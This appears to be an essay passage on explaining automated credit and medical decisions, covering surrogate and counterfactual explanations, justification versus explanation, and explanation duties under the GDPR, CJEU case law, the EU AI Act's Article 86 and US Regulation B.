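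Their main example is an imaginary law school that selects students by their college grades and their scores on the LSAT, an admission test. On invented data for 150 students, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school chooses the network, whose boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, and explains the network's decisions with a straight line that nearly touches the curve at scores around 165. According to the line, a student with a score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. A student who trusted the explanation could raise her average to 3.2 and be rejected again.

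LIME would fit a new line for each applicant, which should reduce this error. Babic and Cohen think it creates another problem, because a line that explains one student's rejection may imply that the school should have admitted another student whom it also rejected. If the two students compare their letters, they will conclude that the school has misled at least one of them.

Babic and Cohen compare this to a prisoner asking a court clerk why the judge denied parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner has no diploma, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The pattern is real, but the judge may not have cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the data equally well. The prisoner might study for a year without improving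 the chance of parole, and lawyers challenging the judge might attack the wrong criterion.

This is a serious objection to presenting an imitation as the rule behind a decision. It is less serious if the school says over what range the line is accurate, since a curve can be steep in one place and flat in another. The school can also avoid imitations by running the network itself on a score of 175 with a range of grade averages, then telling the student that 3.4 is the lowest average accepted with that score. Babic and Cohen agree that letting people experiment with a model this way has some value, but consider it limited. It works well with two inputs, but with hundreds the school has to choose which changes to try, and the student may never hear about the one that would have been easiest for her.

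Test results can't replace information about how people could change a model's decisions. As Vaassen argues, an opaque model can be perfectly reliable and fair and still leave people without that information. A student who learns that the network is right 96% of the time still does not know whether to retake the test or work on her grades. She needs a true account of how the result depends on her scores, but not of the network's internal calculations.

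When someone contests a decision, a second opinion can partly take the place of an explanation. Vaassen mentions that another decision-maker, human or artificial, could check the outcome without anyone explaining the original decision. But if a bank refuses a loan and its file gives the wrong age for the applicant's account, a second officer who reads the same file will probably refuse the loan again. The applicant has no reason to mention the account's age unless she knows that it matters.

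### Restraint and respect

According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, giving reasons has four functions in law: it improves decisions, helps people challenge them, acknowledges the people involved as autonomous, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. They argue that automatic explanations perform only the last function well, mainly because having to give reasons disciplines people but not models, as when a judge must write an opinion.

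Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find the success of that last function worrying. In one line of research they cite, people complied more readily with a computer's request if it came with a justification, even one with no real content. They also cite a 2017 survey of hundreds of papers, which found that research on explanations as a means of transparency had levelled off or declined, while research on using explanations to persuade people and increase their trust had grown. They admit they have no alternative to offer.

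Explanations may even make developers less accountable. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, suggest that when an algorithm seems to give reasons, people may blame it instead of the company that built it, and may also blame the person it decided about. If a bank tells an applicant that another £1,000 of income would have been enough, the refusal can look like her own fault, although she had no say in the rule and may have no way to earn more. Lima and colleagues infer this partly from studies of how people blame machines in general, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They recommend interpretable systems and strict regulation that keeps developers responsible.

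So the reasons that provide restraint have to come from people who can change the system. A bank's managers can explain why they use the network, what they tested and which features they excluded, and a regulator can hold them to what they say. Babic and colleagues argue for something similar, which they call *justification*. They distinguish a *motivating reason*, which moved someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the act whether or not it moved anyone. An explanation is supposed to give motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones.

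The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had argued that a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if the network's decision did not depend on it. Babic and Cohen rejected this in 2023, using the example of a pilot who follows another aircraft closely and has to anticipate when its pilot will slow down. If the lead pilot slows down because of thick cloud but gives the distance between the aircraft as the reason, which would also have been a good one, the two may collide the next time they meet cloud. Courts have to tolerate such gaps between stated and actual reasons because judges often cannot know their own motives, but this does not justify tolerating them in a simple model.

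Their paper with Savulescu gives justification a much larger role. They still favour simple models for critical decisions, but think these are often unavailable for images, text or other complex data. In those cases, they think people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Suppose a network places a patient low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital should defend that position by considering how badly the patient needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how the patient compares with others in the queue, and it should make sure that race played no part. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should leave this moral reasoning to a machine.

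The proposal needs one more step, because good reasons for putting Tom low in the queue are not evidence that the network put him there for those reasons. For all Tom knows, he lost his place because of something like the red sports car. If the hospital cites his poor chance of surviving surgery, it should at least check that the network would move him up if that chance were better. Without this check, the justification has the same fault as the clerk's remark about the diploma.

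Babic and colleagues think that patients who are refused care deserve a "morally sensible story" about why, even if it gives them nothing to act on. A table of error rates does not provide one, however low the rates are. But a hospital shows patients little respect if it gives them a story it has not checked.

### Matching the explanation to the purpose

Several authors now reject a single standard for all models. Babic and colleagues would require a justification for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, such as medical care, but not for each prediction in high-speed financial trading. For many decisions in between, they would let people apply for a justification, much as they can appeal a judgment. Babic and Cohen had earlier opposed a general requirement to use interpretable models because it could reduce accuracy and innovation too much. They tentatively accepted a ban on opaque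 models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake. This ban is narrower than Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. A doctor who makes the final decision can compare the output with other evidence. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medicine a problem insofar as it undermines either of two goals: that a model works beyond the setting it came from, and that doctors and models make good decisions together. Tests in several hospitals address the first goal directly. The second requires studying doctors as they use the model, because its accuracy alone does not show whether they will know when to overrule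 it.

The right explanation also depends on who receives it. *Explanations with a Purpose* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2023) starts from the conflict of interest between those who build a model and those who oversee it, such as a lender and a financial regulator concerned about unequal effects on different groups. The regulator needs information about the whole model, which would be of little use to an applicant who wants to know whether to wait three years for their account to age.

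How much explanation people need depends on how a model's output is used as well as on the stakes. A cancer scan and a parole hearing can both change a life. When a neural network reads the scan, the patient mainly needs the reading to be correct and can't get a better one by behaving differently. A biopsy can also check the result, so a good controlled trial can replace most of what an explanation would provide. A prisoner needs to know which facts counted, in order to correct them or behave differently before the next hearing, and an accuracy rate doesn't provide that information. The patient also needs an explanation if the hospital uses the network's readings to decide who gets the only available surgery slot. A patient who loses that slot can reasonably ask why someone else came first, and the people who set the priorities have to answer.

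## What the law requires to be explained

Several laws entitle rejected loan applicants to reasons for the decision. These laws differ in when they apply and how much detail the reasons must include, but none requires lenders to use a linear model or forbids them to use a neural network.

### The GDPR and a disputed right

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express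 a point of view and contest the decision.

Three more articles cover what an organisation must tell people about their data. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks to see it. For automated decisions of this kind, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved". None of them mentions a right to an explanation, which comes from Recital 71 in the preamble. That recital lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves.

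Legal scholars disagreed about what this meant. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would effectively create such a right. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for instance whether it is less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

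Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* by distinguishing an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. Article 13 requires an organisation to provide information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so that information can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words and presumably means the same thing. The legislators also considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text, but left it in the recital. On this reading, the imaginary lender would have to say that it adds up points for four features, but not why a particular applicant fell short.

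Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it, above all to contest a decision. They also argued that general and specific explanations are not so easy to separate, because someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data it used can work out the decision. An applicant could do this with the lender's rule, 3a + 2b + 2c + 1d ≥ 4, but with a large network it is possible only in principle, because no applicant could do the calculation.

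In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law relies on individuals who mostly lack the time and expertise to use what they are told. They put more hope in duties that apply whether or not anyone complains, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

### Who owes the explanation

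The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled much of the dispute. Its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, dealt with a gap in Article 22. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on the judgment, explains that the agency calculated people's credit scores but did not itself grant or refuse credit. SCHUFA could therefore say it had made no decision, while a bank could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

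The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it to decide whether to make a contract. The agency, which knows the model, must then give the applicant the information. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee simply follow the score. A lender whose officers really weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the article.

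The next important case concerned how much has to be explained. The law firm Arthur Cox's commentary, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes it as building on SCHUFA.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, and the agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret.

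The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although she had been denied the contract because of the assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused to do so because it considered that the agency had explained enough, although the agency had provided no further information. CK challenged the refusal in court.

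The court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this disclosure.

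The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned mainly from the article's purpose, since people cannot effectively exercise their right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The Court also used Recital 71 to interpret the article, so the non-binding status of recitals mattered less than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had expected.

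The wording of the GDPR was less decisive, because its language versions differ. The Dutch version uses the word for "useful" and the Romanian the word for "relevant", while the English "meaningful" can suggest both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the duty is more demanding than it would be under any one of them.

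The organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. This duty applies even when the model is complicated.

It is also not enough to hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The Court mentioned this only as one possibility and left the dispute itself to the Austrian courts.

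The remark about formulas does not distinguish between classes of model. A linear model with 5,000 weights is a formula too long for anyone to take in, and printing it would presumably fail the test. The lender's rule is also a formula, but with four weights and a threshold it is hardly complex, and it could be part of a good answer.

The words "actually applied" may matter just as much. The agency's account of equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it did not fit the result. The Court said the agency had to explain how it had reached its real assessment if that differed from the result it had communicated. A bank that explained a neural network using the rules of a simpler model built to imitate it would run a similar risk wherever the two models disagreed.

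### Checking the answer, and trade secrets

CK wanted to be able to check the agency's explanation, not just receive it. The Court pointed out that another part of Article 15 already lets people see their data and check that it is correct. But she could confirm that the agency had recorded her age correctly and still not know whether age had affected her score in the way the agency claimed. To test that, she might need other people's scores, which are their personal data, or details that the agency considers secret.

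In such cases the organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which must weigh the interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

This is a sensible compromise, because someone other than the agency can check the explanation, but it requires judges or officials who can understand the model. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) questions whether they will have the technical expertise. It also says it is unclear how an organisation could appeal against an order to disclose, and how far black-box algorithms will make compliance difficult. The pending matters it mentions include a complaint in Sweden by the campaign group noyb about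 how Swedbank calculates mortgage rates.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a more explicit right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

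Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in the entry on critical infrastructure. The annex lists uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes for the leasing industry.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It would cover a decision by a loan officer who reads a model's recommendation and follows it. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, human involvement also has no effect on whether an Annex III system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

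It is hard to say whether an applicant can use this right in December 2026. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026, except for certain listed parts, which do not include Article 86 or the chapter it belongs to, Chapter IX. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, and those for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date stayed the same. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide that sets out eleven changes made by the regulation, lists none to Article 86.

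So Article 86 formally applies, but two other provisions weaken it. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring.

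The other provision, Article 111(2), is harder to get around. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Banks and others who use such systems are operators, and all credit models now in use predate December 2027. Read literally, the provision exempts banks from Article 86 for all these models until then, and afterwards for any whose design has not changed significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) A bank that retrains its model every year might lose the exemption, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Unless courts read the provision more generously, few applicants are likely to get an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

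The amending law made one change that helps people look for discrimination. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now, in some circumstances, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, which previously only the providers of those systems could do. A bank, for example, needs such data to compare its error rates across groups.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Borrowers also have a right to an explanation under the GDPR and under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, if a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, consumers can ask for a human review and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. These rights apply even if the processing is not the sole basis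 of the decision.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR, and the British reform

A second omnibus law, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could automate decisions more easily but would still have to provide the safeguards. The law would also let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes unrelated to protecting their data. Kowalski reported on 13 August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering the proposal and that negotiations with the other institutions were likely to follow.

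The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has moved in the same direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. In general, organisations may now make significant decisions by purely automated means, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data. They must give people information about the decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. People in the UK therefore have less power to object to automated decisions, but roughly the same right to be told about them. British courts may consider the CJEU's judgment in CK's case but are not bound by it.

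### Specific reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must either provide a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request one. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or that its internal policies led to the refusal.

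The official commentary on the US Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant may not see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

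The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another is to use the average for all applicants instead. Both methods can be applied directly to the lender's rule for the applicant who has a clean payment record and a home but no steady income or old account.

Two of the sixteen possible applicants score exactly 4, one with a steady income and a home, the other with a clean record and an old account. They average 1.5 points for income, 1 for the payment record, 1 for the account and 0.5 for the home. The refused applicant has 0, 2, 0 and 1 in the same order, which is 1.5 below the average on income and 1 below on the account. If few applicants have a steady income and most have an old account, the account is the larger shortfall when the refused applicant is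 compared with all applicants, as in the feature attributions for the same applicant.

Here the notice can list both reasons, but with thirty features the choice of comparison can determine which four the applicant sees. The commentary allows several methods, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders could not excuse a failure to give specific reasons on the grounds that their model was too complicated to understand. It also warned that lenders using post hoc explanations must be able to check that these are accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said that lenders could not just tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that did not reflect the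 real one.

The circulars are best read as the bureau's interpretation at the time. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so its guidance is a poor basis for long-term plans. But withdrawing a circular helps lenders little, because the Act and the regulation themselves require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complicated models.

### What the refused applicant would receive

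Under the GDPR, the lender could write something like this:

> A computer decided on your application using four facts. You received 2 points for missing no payments and 1 for owning your home. You received none for a steady income, which is worth 3, or for an account older than five years, which is worth 2. Your total was 3, and we lend only to applicants with 4 or more. With either a steady income or an older account, and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, give us your view or contest it.

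The letter tells the applicant which data the lender used, how it used them and what would have changed the result. A very similar letter would probably be enough in the United Kingdom.

The American notice can be much shorter. It could give the reasons as just "no steady income" and "length of time account open", though it must also include some standard information, such as which agency supervises the lender. It would not have to mention points, the threshold or what the applicant could do. Saying only "You scored 3 and needed 4" would not be enough, even though it is true.

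Where Article 86 of the AI Act applies, the lender would also have to describe the system's role. If an officer was involved, the lender might add that the system recommended a refusal, and that the officer read the recommendation along with the application and found no reason in the file to depart from it. The main elements of the decision would again be the missing income and the new account.

If the officer had instead read the file and refused the loan without any scoring system, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and Article 86 of the AI Act would not apply. The American duty to give reasons would still apply, because it covers refusals by people as well as by machines. American credit law therefore largely avoids holding people and machines to different standards.

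None of these letters would tell the applicant why people with old accounts repay more often, or why the lender set the threshold at 4.

### Counterfactuals as a way to comply

A lender with a neural network cannot write out its points, but it can say what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 partly for this purpose. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change, without requiring anyone to examine the model's internal workings. They thought such explanations would go beyond what the GDPR then required, and that lenders could provide them while revealing little about their models.

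To find one, a computer looks for an altered record x′ that makes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here x is the applicant's real record, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises a record that misses the desired output, and the second penalises a record that is far from the real one. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance d has to make changes in different units, such as pounds and years, comparable. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide each change by a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature, then add up the results. Suppose an applicant would get the loan with either £15,000 more income or £3,000 more in savings. If people typically differ by £10,000 in income and £1,500 in savings, the distances are 1.5 and 2, and the applicant is told about income. If savings typically differ by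 £3,000 instead, the savings distance falls to 1, and the applicant is told about savings, even though the model is the same.

The lender can therefore influence the advice through its measure of distance, or by choosing among several true counterfactuals. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) develop this objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, arguing that an organisation that decides which facts to highlight gains power over the people it advises and may use that power in its own interest. To choose the most helpful fact, the lender would have to know a great deal about the applicant's life, which the applicant may not want to share. The paper makes the same point about the American practice of listing principal reasons.

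They also object that changes on a form do not correspond neatly to changes in a person's life. A counterfactual holds everything else fixed, but other things rarely stay the same for long. If the refused applicant waits three years for the account to age and misses one payment in the meantime, the score is 2 + 1 = 3 again. The lender may also have retrained its model by then. A counterfactual is true of the decision already made, but an applicant can easily mistake it for a promise about the next one. A lender could reduce this risk by saying how long it will honour the counterfactual.

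Counterfactuals also fall short of some legal requirements. The CJEU requires that people be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, but a counterfactual includes only the features it changes. "With a steady income you would have got the loan" does not reveal that the lender also considered missed payments. In the United States, the same sentence would omit another principal reason for the refusal, the young account.

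These objections are good reasons to send more than a single counterfactual. A lender can meet several of them by listing the data it used, giving more than one counterfactual and including changes the applicant could realistically make. Counterfactuals also have a legal advantage, because a court can check one by having the lender rerun the network, without having to understand how the network works.

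### What the duties mean for the choice of model

European and American law both require lenders to give the real reasons for their decisions and let them choose which model to use. That choice mostly affects how much work it takes to find the reasons and how sure lenders can be of them.

A clerk can produce every letter above from the points table by simple arithmetic. An additive model is almost as convenient because each curve gives one factor a separate score, which both methods in the American commentary require. The reasons are true of the fitted model, though another equally accurate model might have produced different reasons.

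In a neural network, a factor may have no separate score. The same problem can arise in a small model whose features interact. The second imaginary lender approves anyone who has either a job and a clean payment record or a guarantor and a deposit. An applicant with none of these would still be refused after gaining any one of them. Testing one change at a time would make every factor appear irrelevant, so the lender would have no principal reason to state. The lender would have to test pairs of changes, and with hundreds of features the number of combinations grows quickly.

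Attribution methods such as SHAP avoid this problem, but they often differ on which features matter most, and a regulator could ask why the lender trusts the one it chose. A lender can reasonably accept having to defend that choice if its network is much more accurate than a scorecard. If the network is only slightly better, defending its explanations may be more work than the added accuracy is worth. This argument for simple models is weaker and more practical than Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions.

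From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be designed to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This still does not ban any class of model, and a network with well-tested explanations might satisfy it. The Act may give simple rules one advantage, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people. If the lender's managers had chosen the weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 themselves, the points table would probably not be an AI system, and Article 86 would not cover it. The table might fall under the Act if a training procedure had found the same weights in the records of past borrowers, although the applicant could follow it just as easily.
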